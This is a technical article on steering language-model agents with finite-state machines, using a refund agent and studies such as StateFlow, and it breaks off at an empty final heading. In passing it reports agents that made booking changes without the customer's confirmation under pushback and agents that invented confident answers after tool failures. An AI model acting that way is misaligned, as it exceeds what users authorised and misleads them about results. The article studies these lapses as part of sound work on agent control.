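# Finite-state machines as controllers for language-model agents

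## What a state machine is and how it can steer an agent

A finite-state machine describes behaviour as a fixed list of situations, called states, and rules for which state can follow which. Engineers have used state machines for decades to design circuits, thermostats and traffic lights. A language-model agent is a program that calls a large language model repeatedly, lets it use tools such as a customer database or a payment system, and stops when the task ends. After every message and every tool result, the agent's controller determines what the agent does next. In many current agents, the model itself is the controller. Alternatively, developers can write the order of steps as a state machine and have ordinary code enforce it.

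### The ReAct loop

The common way to leave the decision to the model is the ReAct loop, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). At each step the model receives the history of all observations and actions so far and picks the next action. Yao and colleagues added a kind of action in which the model writes down its reasoning. This doesn't change anything in the outside world, but the reasoning joins the history and so influences later choices.

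*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends a prompt to the model. If the model outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back. The loop ends when the model outputs a message to the user instead of another tool call. At every step, the model has to infer again from the growing prompt how far the task has come.

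### States, guards and outputs

A state machine keeps what a system needs to know about its past in one place, its current state. Lee and Seshia, in *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, define a state as "a summary of the past", meaning everything about the past that still affects how the system reacts to present or future inputs. Their example is a counter for a parking garage with $M$ spaces. Its states are the numbers from 0 to $M$, because the counter only needs to track how many cars are inside, not which ones came and went.

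A transition leads from one state to another (or back to the same one), and its guard is the condition that must hold for the machine to take it. In the garage, the guard on the transition from 0 to 1 is "a car arrives and no car leaves". Without "no car leaves", the counter would miscount whenever one car enters as another leaves.

The kind of machine that suits an agent best is the Mealy machine, which George Mealy of Bell Labs described in 1955. It consists of six parts, $(S, X, Y, \delta, \lambda, s_0)$:

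- $S$, a finite set of states
- $X$, a finite set of inputs
- $Y$, a finite set of outputs
- $\delta: S \times X \to S$, the transition function, which gives the next state
- $\lambda: S \times X \to Y$, the output function
- $s_0$, the start state

If the machine is in state $s_n$ when input $x_n$ arrives, then

$$s_{n+1} = \delta(s_n, x_n), \qquad y_n = \lambda(s_n, x_n).$$

Because $\delta$ is a function, every pair of state and input has exactly one next state. A diagram with guards on its arrows doesn't guarantee this, because two guards may hold at once, or none may. To handle the case where none holds, designers usually add a default transition from that state.

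In a Moore machine, which Edward Moore published a year after Mealy, the output depends only on the state, so $\lambda: S \to Y$. When the first car enters an empty garage, Lee and Seshia's Mealy counter outputs 1, while their Moore counter still outputs 0, the count at the moment the car arrived. Any Mealy machine can be converted into a Moore machine, but the Moore machine may need more states. *Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents*, an essay that treats the Mealy machine as a minimal agent that receives observations and outputs actions, does the conversion by splitting each state into one copy for each output the machine can produce on entering it, which gives up to $|S| \times |Y|$ states. Lee and Seshia call the result only "almost equivalent" because, under their convention, each output comes one step late. The essay takes the output from the state the machine has just entered,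 which removes the delay.

### A refund agent

For a language-model agent, the inputs are user messages and tool results, and the outputs are model calls and tool calls. Consider an online shop's refund agent with seven states: Identify, Look up order, Check eligibility, Get approval, Refund, Close and Hand off. It starts in Identify. Close and Hand off are final, meaning that the run stops there. (The six-part definition has no final states, because a garage counter never finishes. An agent needs them.)

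The machine has ten input events. Customer messages produce three of them: *details given* (an email address or an order number), *person requested* and *other message*. Tools produce the other seven: *record found*, *eligible*, *ineligible*, *approved*, *rejected*, *paid* and *tool failed*, which covers an error or an empty search. A human supervisor decides whether to approve, and the agent receives the decision as a tool result.

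| Current state | Event | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | details given | search the customer records | Identify |
| Identify | record found | ask for the order number | Look up order |
| Look up order | details given | fetch the order | Look up order |
| Look up order | record found | run the eligibility check | Check eligibility |
| Check eligibility | eligible | send the case to the supervisor | Get approval |
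| Check eligibility | ineligible | explain the refusal | Close |
| Get approval | approved | pay the refund | Refund |
| Get approval | rejected | explain the refusal | Close |
| Refund | paid | confirm the payment | Close |
| Check eligibility, Get approval or Refund | tool failed | pass the case to a person | Hand off |
| Any non-final state | person requested | pass the case to a person | Hand off |
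| Any non-final state | anything else (default) | write a reply | no change |

Five non-final states and ten events make 50 pairs. The table spells out 17 of them and leaves 33 to the default.

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. This event is an *other message*, so the machine stays in Identify and calls the model, which writes a request for an email address. The customer sends one (*details given*), and the machine searches the customer records. The search succeeds (*record found*), the machine moves to Look up order, and the model writes a request for the order number. When the customer sends the number, the event is *details given* again, but the output is now a call to the order system because the state has changed. The order is found, the machine moves to Check eligibility, and the check shows that the purchase is within the return period. The case then goes to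 the supervisor, and the machine waits in Get approval.

The customer gets impatient and writes "just refund me". This counts as another *other message*, so the machine stays in its current state and the model writes a polite reply. Then the supervisor approves, and the machine enters Refund and calls the payment system. The payment goes through, and the run ends in Close with a confirmation.

The Mealy form needs fewer states here. A Moore version would need three copies of the "Look up order" state, one to ask for the order number, one to fetch the order and one to reply to anything else.

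### Where the fit is loose

A Mealy machine has a finite set of inputs, and customers write whatever they like. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) makes a related point about the model itself: it has no closed set of action symbols, and it acts on its entire context at once, where a classical machine reads one symbol at a time. So the agent needs a sorting step in front of the machine that turns each text into one of the ten events. (Some designs relax this requirement; in *StateFlow* by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), for instance, the transition function reads the whole message history.)

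Tool results are easy to sort because a payment system returns a code, which one line of a program can map to *paid* or *tool failed*. Sorting customer messages takes a keyword test or another model call. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, calls this step routing and lists refund requests among its examples. Both methods make mistakes. Sikaroudi (2026) concedes in *Concordat* that a search for the word "yes" as a sign of consent would accept "yes, but not that one". Some messages also fit two events, such as an order number followed by a demand to speak to a human, so the sorting step has to rank the events.

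The harm a sorting mistake can do depends on which source the designer chose for the consequential events. In the refund agent, only *approved* leads to a payment, and that event comes from the supervisor's tool. A misread customer message can cause an unnecessary search or handoff, but it cannot move the machine into Refund.

The other mismatch is that the output function gives one fixed output for each state and input, whereas a language model can reply differently to the same prompt. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) deals with this by defining an "agentic machine" that leaves the model outside. The machine has a set of states, a function from states to prompts, and a function that takes a state and the model's reply and returns the next state. Both functions are deterministic, but the model need not be. In these terms, the refund machine's output is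 the request to the model, and the reply comes from outside, much as the customer's messages do.

That makes the mathematics neater but doesn't make the replies more reliable. The table guarantees that an order lookup comes before an eligibility check, but not that the model copies the order number correctly into the call. If a digit is wrong, the machine will go on to check another customer's order.

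### Who picks the next state

Anthropic distinguishes workflows, where models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, where the model directs its own process. In a third design, between these two, the model chooses among the moves that a state machine permits. The example of the impatient customer shows how the three designs differ.

**Code picks.** This is the design in the table. "Just refund me" is classified as *other message*, the transition function returns Get approval, and the model only words the reply. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of the source code of 13 coding agents, finds something close to this in Agentless and AutoCodeRover, where code orders the phases and the model makes decisions within each one. Another of the 13, Prometheus, runs a ReAct loop inside each node of a graph, but code chooses the route between nodes using guards, which test recorded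 facts such as whether the agent has reproduced the bug.

**The model chooses tools without a state machine.** The refund procedure is a paragraph in the prompt, and the model can call any tool at every turn. When the customer pushes, only the instruction to wait for approval keeps the model from calling the payment tool. In nine of the 13 agents in *Inside the Scaffold*, the model has this freedom over tools. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) reports the same design in Codex CLI, OpenCode and Ark, a small research prototype. Each runs a plain while loop in which the model selects every tool.

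*LLM-as-Code* (2026) objects that asking a model what to do next means sampling the next step from a probability distribution, so the chance of a fully correct run shrinks as runs get longer. If each choice is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a run of nine choices is flawless about 91% of the time and a run of fifty about 61%. These figures are correct but slightly overstate the risk of failure, because they count every error as fatal, and a model that reads an error message can often try something else. The objection is strongest for steps that are hard to reverse, such as paying out money.

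Even in the ReAct loop, fixed code outside the model always appends the result and calls the model again. O'Connor removes that code too, and has the model write the program that determines its own next turn.

**The model picks among permitted transitions.** In this version of the refund agent, the model in Get approval can answer the customer or hand the case off, but the payment tool is not on its list. Sikaroudi's Concordat, a Python library, takes this approach. The developer marks each tool with the state in which it is legal and the state it leads to. If a call can lead to more than one state, the tool's return value determines which. At every turn the library shows the model only the legal tools, and if the model calls any other tool, the library returns an error before the call has any effect. The model's tool calls are thus inputs that the machine accepts or rejects, rather than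 outputs of the machine as in the table above. Sikaroudi's example is a smaller refund agent that verifies identity, proposes an amount and waits for a human decision.

Sikaroudi compared this design with an ordinary tool-calling agent on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. With cooperative customers, neither agent broke the rule. Sikaroudi then told the simulated customers to push back once, with lines like "just do it and stop asking". The ordinary agent made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with gpt-4.1. The Concordat agent made none, but this was almost guaranteed because the library and the measurement used the same test for a "yes". The ordinary agent's lapses and the modest effect on task success are more informative.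 With Haiku, the Concordat agent passed 105 runs and the ordinary agent passed 112; with gpt-4.1, they passed 22 and 20. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Restricting the choice of tools had side effects. In the first live run, the model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list, so Sikaroudi added a note to the prompt explaining that tools appear step by step. With Haiku, the Concordat agent failed 13 runs that the ordinary agent passed, and in 11 of them it stopped trying to handle the stubborn customer and transferred the call to a human. Restricting tools may also require more computation. Bolin lists changing tools mid-conversation among the things that stop Codex from reusing earlier computation on the prompt, and the tool list changes often when it depends on the state. In Sikaroudi's tests, the two agents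 cost about the same. The restricted agent cost $1.64 against the ordinary agent's $1.76 in the first Haiku run under pressure, and $3.47 against $3.13 with gpt-4.1, where its conversations ran longer.

*MarkovSim* (2026) combines these designs. Its agents, which set up engineering simulations, run a ReAct loop inside each state and follow a state machine between states. While drafting a plan, an agent can move to the Ask human state whenever it needs information or a review, but it reaches the Accept state only after an engineer has approved the plan.

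## Writing the states and transitions by hand

To write a table like the refund machine's above, developers usually start from a run that goes well and then add the ways it can go wrong. StateFlow (Wu et al.) gave the first full procedure for doing this with language models, and the steps below mostly follow it.

### From a normal run to states

The designer first writes down the normal course of the task. For a refund, that means finding the customer, finding the order, checking eligibility, getting approval, paying and confirming. Example runs are a good source for these steps, though they may need correcting. Wu and colleagues based their state machine for database questions on a worked example in a ReAct prompt, where the model guesses a table name, gets an error, lists the tables, reads the columns of one and then writes a query that works. They kept these steps but moved listing the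 tables and reading the columns to the start.

Next, the designer divides the course of the interaction into states. Two moments need separate states if the same event should lead to different steps, as *details given* does in Identify and Look up order. A first and a second polite reply to an impatient customer can share a state.

Splitting a state helps most when it covers several kinds of action. Wu and colleagues also tested ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. Their machine had seven states, and in one of them, Pick, the model had to walk around, open cupboards and take the right object. Of 21 failed tasks, 15 ended in that state. They then split the mixed states so that each handled one kind of action, which made ten states. Success rose from 83.3% to 88.8% and the cost fell by 15%, although success on tasks involving two objects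 fell slightly, from 62.7% to 58.8%. It seems sensible to start with broad states and split one only when many failures occur in it, because every extra state brings more transitions to write and maintain.

### Instructions and tools

Each state gets its own instruction for the model and its own tools. In Identify, the instruction might be to ask for an email address and promise nothing about the refund, and the only tool is the customer search. In Get approval, the model only has to explain that the request is under review, so it needs no tools. In Refund, code can copy the amount and the account from the order record into the payment call. The model writes nothing until the confirmation, so it can't get a digit wrong in the payment call.

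In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) built customer-support agents this way. One state in their loan procedure, Risk Assessment, holds a task description, a single risk-evaluation tool and two guards on the tool's result. The guards send the run to one state if the risk level is "acceptable" and to another if it is "high". Each transition replaces the previous prompt and tools. They found that models sometimes used an example value from a tool's description instead of the customer's own, such as a credit score of 700 for a customer who had given 720. This happened less often when the model saw only the current state's tools.

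Narrow states can also hide too much information from the agent, as happened when Sikaroudi's agent treated an earlier result as unreliable. Each state's instruction should therefore include what was settled in earlier states.

### What triggers a transition

Code can decide that an event has happened by matching text, by reading a tool's return code or by asking a model.

**String matching** works best when the designer dictates the text. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami, 2025) describes an assistant for photonics research whose first state prompts the model to answer only "Relevant: Yes" or "Relevant: No". The typical error occurs when a message has the right meaning but the wrong wording. In a StateFlow tutorial from AG2, an open-source agent framework, an illustrative transition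 function sends the run back to the programming agent if the last message is exactly "exitcode: 1" and otherwise moves on. Any other exit code, or the same code followed by an error message, would count as success. It is safer to test for success and treat everything else as failure.

**Return codes** are easy to read and leave no room for interpretation, but a tool can return a success code with a wrong answer. *SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) sent four searches to one commercial service, filtering by job seniority and company size. All four returned the standard web success code, 200, and no error field. The correctly written search found 28,417 results. Writing "vice_president" instead of "vp" gave none, and writing the size range with a hyphen instead of a comma gave 160,884, the same number as leaving the filter out. An order system with this fault could return a stranger's order, and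 the refund agent would register *record found*. The guard should also compare the email address on the order with the customer's.

Where no exact comparison exists, a model can inspect the result, as it does in *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), a set of components that developers can add to an agent. These inspections are sometimes wrong. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), a model that saw the results of a consistency check flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of the clean ones. The proposed design retries a suspect call. If the result fails again, the program withholds it if the check is exact, but only attaches a warning if the check was learned from data and may be wrong.

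**A model's judgement** is left for questions that neither text nor codes can settle, such as whether a traveller has given enough information to book a trip. The travel agent in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (2026) makes an extra model call at every such branching point. The typical error is a confident misreading. Bhavsar and colleagues had a model score its own confidence before answering. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores differed from its actual accuracy by 0.325 on average, mostly because they were too high, and rescaling them halved the gap.

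Designers sometimes accept misreadings deliberately. *CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-state medical assistant that held more than 55,000 conversations with patients. A classifier that takes a language model's verdict as one of its inputs decides whether to enter the Emergency state. It caught only 49% of the emergencies in a test set, and 72% of its alarms were correct. The clinicians had chosen a strict threshold because every alarm goes to a doctor on call, and they relied on a separate questionnaire to catch what the classifier missed. The designer of a guard like this has to decide which mistake is worse and how to catch it.

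### Error states and caps

If a machine covers only the normal course, the model has to improvise when a tool fails. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents recovered correctly from tool faults in 19% to 68% of cases, and that 6% to 26% of the runs with a fault ended in a confident, invented answer. The invented answers began when an agent accepted bad data before any retry. An error state can't prevent this unless a guard detects the fault, so the check belongs right after the tool call.

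Designers can use one general error state or several specific ones. Wu and colleagues point out that separate states allow separate remedies but make the machine more complex. The refund agent can safely repeat a failed customer search, but repeating a payment that seems to have failed might pay the customer twice, because a payment can go through even when the reply is lost. This justifies one extra state, Check payment, in which the machine looks up whether the payment went through.

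Finally, the machine needs a cap on the number of steps, because the default transition could keep a customer who never gives an email address in Identify forever. Enforcing a cap requires counting, which makes the machine an extended state machine, one that also stores variables for its guards to test. A counter for one kind of failure stops a hopeless search early, while a counter for the whole run also catches loops between states. The designer must also decide what happens at the cap. After five rounds of searching, Bhavsar and colleagues' assistant tells the user that it couldn't reach high confidence. For refunds, the obvious choice is to hand the case to a person.

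### The refund agent's full table

With these additions, the refund agent has six non-final states and eleven events. The new event, *not paid*, means the payment system has no record of the refund. A dash means the default, which is a reply and no change of state.

| Event | Identify | Look up order | Check eligibility | Get approval | Refund | Check payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| details given | Identify | Look up order | – | – | – | – |
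| record found | Look up order | Check eligibility | – | – | – | – |
| eligible | – | – | Get approval | – | – | – |
| ineligible | – | – | Close | – | – | – |
| approved | – | – | – | Refund | – | – |
| rejected | – | – | – | Close | – | – |
| paid | – | – | – | – | Close | Close |
| not paid | – | – | – | – | – | Hand off |
| tool failed | Identify; third time Hand off | Look up order; third time Hand off | Hand off | Hand off | Check payment | Hand off |
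| person requested | Hand off | Hand off | Hand off | Hand off | Hand off | Hand off |
| other message | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The fortieth event of a run also leads to Hand off, unless that event would end the run anyway. The outputs are the same as before, except that a failed payment call now makes the machine look up the payment. After *not paid*, a person takes over, because the first payment might only be delayed and a second attempt could pay the customer twice.

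A program can check that the only way into Refund is the event *approved* in Get approval. Writing out the dashes also exposes gaps that the shorter table hid. Suppose a customer notices a wrong order number while the case is with the supervisor and sends the right one. The cell for this event, *details given*, holds a dash, so the customer gets a polite reply while the supervisor goes on to judge the wrong order. A more careful design would withdraw the request and return to Look up order.

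### StateFlow

Wu and colleagues define their machine as $\langle S, s_0, F, \delta, \Gamma, \Omega \rangle$. $S$ and $s_0$ mean the same as in the Mealy machine, and $F$ is the set of final states. $\Gamma$ is the set of all possible messages, which can be prompts, model replies or feedback from tools, and $\Gamma^*$ stands for the history, a list of such messages. The last two parts are

$$\delta: S \times \Gamma^* \to S, \qquad \omega: \Gamma^* \to \Gamma \ \text{ for each } \omega \in \Omega.$$

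Each state has a list of output functions $\omega$, and each function reads the history and produces one new message. The outputs belong to states, as in a Moore machine. The history takes the place of a separate set of inputs. The algorithm is short:

1. Put the task into the history and enter $s_0$.
2. Run the current state's output functions in order, adding each message to the history.
3. Apply $\delta$ to get the next state.
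4. Repeat from step 2 until the machine reaches a final state or the cap on transitions.

(The published pseudocode sets a counter to zero and compares it with the cap but never increases it, so as printed it caps nothing.)

The machine for database questions has six states: Init, Observe, Solve, Verify, Error and End. Init always lists the tables. In Observe, the model reads the columns of the relevant tables, and in Solve it writes a query. From Solve, Verify or Error, a successful command to describe a table leads to Solve, a successful query leads to Verify, and any error message leads to Error. In Verify, the model judges whether the result answers the question, and if so it submits the answer and the run ends. The machine chooses nearly all of these transitions by string matching and relies on a model's judgement only for the last.

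Wu and colleagues compared the machine with ReAct on 1,034 database tasks, 200 Bash command-line tasks and the 134 tasks of ALFWorld. For the database tasks, they also rewrote the ReAct prompt to describe the machine's workflow. The table gives success rates, with the total cost of the model calls in brackets.

| Task and model | StateFlow | ReAct | ReAct, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-3.5 | 63.7% ($3.82) | 50.7% ($17.73) | 57.7% ($18.05) |
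| Database, GPT-4 | 69.3% ($36) | 60.2% ($147) | 57.9% ($141) |
| Bash, GPT-3.5 | 36.0% ($0.63) | 32.5% ($3.28) | not tested |
| Bash, GPT-4 | 39.0% ($5.02) | 31.5% ($20.40) | not tested |
| ALFWorld, GPT-3.5 | 83.3% ($2.60) | 55.5% ($6.60) | not tested |

These models are long superseded, so the size of the gaps is a poor guide to current agents, but the comparison with the rewritten prompt is still useful. With GPT-3.5, describing the better workflow in the prompt closed about half of the gap. With GPT-4, it slightly lowered performance, and the state machine still led by 11 points. So the machine did more than supply a good plan, though its prompts also differed from ReAct's in length and examples.

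Most of the saving came from the shorter prompts. With GPT-3.5, both methods took between five and six turns per database task. The ReAct prompt, which included four worked examples, had 2,043 tokens, and the program resent it at every turn. The longest StateFlow instruction had 400 tokens. On average, StateFlow used 3,128 input tokens per task and ReAct used 16,456. Output was similar, at 281 tokens for StateFlow and 348 for ReAct. The saving would probably be smaller today, because systems such as Codex reuse earlier computation on an unchanged prompt.

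A variant of StateFlow left every instruction in the history instead of showing the model only the current one. It solved 60.8% of the database tasks with GPT-3.5 and 70.4% with GPT-4, close to the original's results, but cost more ($5.59 and $49.20), so hiding the other instructions mainly saved money. A state machine can also be slower and more expensive if its states add model calls. Bhavsar and colleagues' assistant answered 85% of questions correctly, compared with 77% for a single call, but each question took 54.6 seconds instead of 16.4 and cost 1.7 cents instead of 0.6.

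Wu and colleagues then removed single states from the database machine, using GPT-3.5:

| Machine | Success | Failed commands | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six states | 63.7% | 6.8% | $3.82 |
| Without Verify | 62.3% | 6.0% | $3.68 |
| Without Error | 58.8% | 11.6% | $4.05 |
| Without Observe | 57.8% | 17.0% | $4.64 |

The Verify state helped very little. Making Observe a separate state added about six points compared with only telling the model, in the Solve instruction, to look at the columns if necessary. However, no state machine could make up for a model that was too weak. On ALFWorld, the small open model Mistral 7B reached just 6% with StateFlow.

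### When the state decides what the model reads

StateFlow's instructions change with the state, but its history keeps growing. In *MarkovSim*, the engineering agent from the previous section, the state also determines how much of the history the model receives. Once an engineer has approved a plan, the agent works through it one step at a time. In the Generation state it writes a script for the simulation software, and in Verification it runs the script and checks the result. If a check fails, it moves to Refinement, revises the script and returns to Verification. If the checks pass, the program saves the step and the next one begins in Generation. The machine also has an Ask human state and an Exception state for recovering when the agent itself fails. To change state, the model calls a tool with the name of the next state, and code rejects any move the machine doesn't allow.

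Each time the agent newly enters one of the three working states, the program replaces the conversation so far with a fresh context containing the state's name, the plan for the current step and an inventory of everything built so far. Scripts, test results and notes on failed attempts stay on disk, where the agent can look them up. The agent also reads the instruction for each state from a file on entry. It can read the software's documentation only in Verification, so it writes its first script from memory and looks things up after an error. The program does keep the conversation when the agent asks the engineer a question, so that the exchange isn't cut off.

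The agent entered each working state with about 11,000 tokens of context and never exceeded 55,000, even though one run took 1,144 model calls. It solved six benchmark problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the reference value. After a fixed number of failed refinements, it asked the engineer for help; in the tests, another language model played the engineer. Both failed runs involved a fault that had passed the checks for the step where it arose. In one, a mix-up of units became apparent only when the agent extracted the results, and the attempted repair damaged the engineering model. In the other, a stress value had the wrong sign and the error went unnoticed.

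This shows that resetting the context at transitions can keep it small in very long runs. But the tests didn't include a version without the resets or one without the state machine, so they don't show how much each contributed to the 16 successes.

### Isolating the machine's contribution

Balaji and colleagues came closer to a controlled test. They gave the same support procedures to the same models, once as a single long prompt with all tools and once as a state machine. A conversation scored zero if the agent left out, added or misplaced a single tool call, and otherwise the score was the share of correct parameters. Across 703 conversations, the machine raised GPT-4o from 0.564 to 0.717 and GPT-4o-mini from 0.437 to 0.649. (Both models are old by now.)

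For these two models, the whole gain came from conversations in which something went wrong. When every tool worked and the customer supplied everything, GPT-4o scored 0.871 with the prompt and 0.873 with the machine. When a tool failed, the machine raised its score from 0.511 to 0.857, and when information was missing, from 0.309 to 0.530. Agents with only a prompt often carried on despite the problem. The scoring favours the machine, since the correct response to a failure was to make no further calls along the blocked path, which the machine enforces.

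The most careful measurement is by Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*. Their agent manages a purchasing project of ten steps over 44 turns. The simulated user asks for steps out of order, cancels one halfway through and mentions finished steps again, which the agent must not repeat without an explicit order. A run counts as a success only if the agent handles every step correctly. Zhang and colleagues kept the model and the tasks fixed and varied how the state of the project reached the agent. (A model derives the machine from the user's instructions here, but the comparison matters for hand-written machines too.) The open model Qwen3-235B, over 128 runs per condition, had these success rates:

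| What the agent gets | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| An accurate checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| An instruction from the machine at every turn | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| The same instruction, and the machine blocks forbidden steps | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The design nearly guarantees the 0.98, because a program with no memory that carried out every request scored 0.99 behind the same block. The rise from 0.55 to 0.84 is more informative, because the agent could ignore both the checklist and the instruction. It followed "already done" far more reliably when the machine applied it to the current request than when the agent had to find it on a list.

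When the model reasoned before each reply, these differences shrank, and those between neighbouring rows were no longer statistically significant. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning, succeeded in all 32 runs using only the conversation, after the instructions stated that each step should happen only once. A strong model may therefore not need a state machine for a task of this size.

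Blocking forbidden changes raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 0.39 to 0.54 on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to the benchmark that Sikaroudi used. The blocking made no difference to a smaller model that rarely attempted such changes.

The gains also depend on the sorter that matches each request to a step before the machine uses it. When another model reworded all the user's requests, the sorter still matched almost 98% of them correctly, but its few mistakes lowered success from 1.00 to 0.78 with blocking and from 0.92 to 0.58 with instructions alone. Agents that had only the conversation or the checklist did no worse than before. After a sorting mistake, the machine could mark an unfinished step as done, and the agent followed the machine. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the machine show which step it has matched to a request, and ask the user when it finds no match.

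## Checking the machine and reading its logs

Once the refund procedure is a table, a program can check it for some kinds of flaws before the agent serves any customers. For example, it can determine whether the agent could pay a refund without checking eligibility, or whether a run could get stuck. If the procedure is a paragraph in a prompt, developers can only run the agent many times and count how often these things happen.

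### Checks before a run

The table defines a graph, with an arrow from one state to another wherever some event leads from the first to the second. A state is reachable if a chain of arrows leads to it from the start state. To find the reachable states, a program starts with Identify, adds every state that an arrow from Identify leads to, does the same for each state it has added, and stops when it finds no new states. With the refund agent's full table, it first adds Look up order and Hand off, then Check eligibility, then Get approval and Close, then Refund, and finally Check payment, so all eight states are reachable.

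If a state is never reached, the developer usually forgot to connect it. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs, accepted a workflow with an unconnected step and gave no warning.

The same search can check the order of steps. To find out whether the agent could ever pay a refund without checking eligibility, we can delete Check eligibility and all its arrows, then search again from Identify. The program finds Look up order and Hand off, then stops, because the only other arrow out of Look up order led to the deleted state. The search no longer reaches Refund, so every path from Identify to Refund in the full machine goes through Check eligibility.

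A developer might add a shortcut that sends orders under $20 straight from Look up order to Get approval. With Check eligibility deleted, the search will still find a path from Identify to Refund, through Look up order and Get approval. The program can print this path so the developer can decide whether to allow it.

A stricter test deletes only the arrow for the event *eligible*, because the machine can enter a state without passing the check inside it. The search then reaches Check eligibility, Close and Hand off, but not Get approval or Refund. A payment therefore requires the result *eligible*.

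The program finds dead ends by searching backwards from the final states. Any state the search doesn't reach can't lead to a final state. The refund agent has no dead ends, since *person requested* leads to Hand off from everywhere. A run could still loop without finishing, so the program also looks for loops and checks what limits each one. In the refund agent, the limit is the cap of forty events. The cap doesn't help when a supervisor never answers, because waiting produces no events, so a case can sit in Get approval forever unless the approval tool reports a timeout as *tool failed*.

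Chen and colleagues describe a multi-agent workflow that looped without a bound and cost $47,000 in a single run, when a bounded run should have stayed under $50. In their reconstruction, an analysis step passes its work to a verification step, which always passes it back. Each step looks fine by itself, but the workflow has no transition to an end state.

The search treats every arrow as usable, even if its guard can never hold. It may therefore find a path to Refund that no real run could take, but if it finds no path, none exists. This result also depends on code enforcing the table. If the model could call the payment tool in Identify, it could pay out money without the machine ever entering Refund, so the program should also check each state's tool list.

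### Faults that the arrows don't show

Checking the graph alone misses most faults in real workflows. Chen and colleagues collected 861 problem reports from 13 frameworks and classed 783 of them as faults in a workflow's logic. Only about a quarter of these faults, such as a route to a misspelled step name, were visible in the graph. The rest depended on what the steps do. In one, parallel steps wrote to the same variable and one result silently overwrote the other. In others, the step requesting human confirmation ran before there was anything to confirm.

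The refund agent could have a fault like this. Suppose the developer adds the transition suggested earlier, so that a corrected order number takes the machine from Get approval back to Look up order. The second order still gets its own check, because every path from Look up order to Refund goes through Check eligibility. But the supervisor may have approved the first order just before the correction arrived. If that approval comes through late, when the machine is back in Get approval with the second order, the machine receives the event *approved* and refunds the second order. The transitions are all correct, but the machine lacks a guard that compares the order number on the approval with the current one.

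APSIS, a checker by Chen and colleagues, looks for such faults by labelling the graph with details such as whether a step needs a certain input and how the workflow merges simultaneous writes. On 135 faulty workflows and their corrected versions, it found 84% of the faults, including 46 that the arrows alone didn't reveal, and 91% of its alarms were correct. It also found 36 previously unknown faults in real workflows. Chen and colleagues excluded faults that don't show up in the workflow as written, such as poor answers from the model, so the 84% doesn't cover them.

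A program can also track what each value depends on. In *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a language for writing agent workflows, a value that a model produces starts as "proposed". It becomes "validated" after checks on its format and "committed" once it meets a further rule, which can include human approval. When a value changes, the program can invalidate everything derived from it. In the refund agent, the approval would depend on the order number, so correcting the number would cancel the approval.

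A guard can also be present without checking anything. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which examines silent failures in an agent system in daily use, describes a remedy in which whoever adds a guard must deliberately cause the violation it targets and confirm that the guard fires. For the refund agent, that would mean submitting an order from last year and checking that the result is *ineligible*.

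### How small risks add up

The case for coded transitions rests largely on the length of runs. If a model departs from the procedure with probability $p$ at each of $n$ steps, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one departure is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 50$, the probability that a run contains at least one departure is $1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395$, which is consistent with the 61% of flawless runs given earlier.

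Independence is a strong assumption, because errors tend to cluster. An ambiguous sentence in the prompt might mislead the model repeatedly in one kind of case and never in others. Without the assumption, the figure could be between 1%, if the same few runs contained all the errors, and 50%, if no run contained more than one. The 39.5% is near the top of this range, so the true figure could be much lower.

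If code makes all fifty transitions, the model can't skip or reorder a step. The code may have a bug, but a bug in a transition does the same thing every time, so it's much easier to find in testing.

The risk remains wherever a model judges whether a guard holds. If a run includes ten such judgements, each with a 2% error rate, about 18% of runs would still contain at least one wrong transition ($1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.183$). The risk depends on how many transitions a model judges and what those transitions can do. The kettle run had nine events, five from tools and four from sorting the customer's messages. If a model did the sorting with a 2% error rate, about 8% of such runs would contain a mistake, but none of these mistakes could trigger a payment.

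Retries can turn the same arithmetic to the agent's advantage, provided that a guard checks each attempt. Thompson (2025), in *Managing the Stochastic*, works this out for coding agents. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that one attempt passes its guard. A step fails all of its $R$ attempts with probability $(1-\epsilon)^R$, so for $K$ steps in a row to succeed with probability at least $\delta$, the agent needs

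$$R \ge \frac{\ln(1 - \delta^{1/K})}{\ln(1 - \epsilon)}.$$

Even if only half of all attempts pass, eight attempts per step are enough to get through ten steps 95% of the time.

The formula fails if $\epsilon$ is zero. In Thompson's tests, which used small models, StarCoder2 never solved a password task on the first attempt but solved it in 66% of trials when it could retry with the error messages. The much smaller DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B failed every trial of the same task, with or without retries. The formula gives the probability of passing the guards, which equals the probability of a correct result only if the guards are right.

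### What a log can locate

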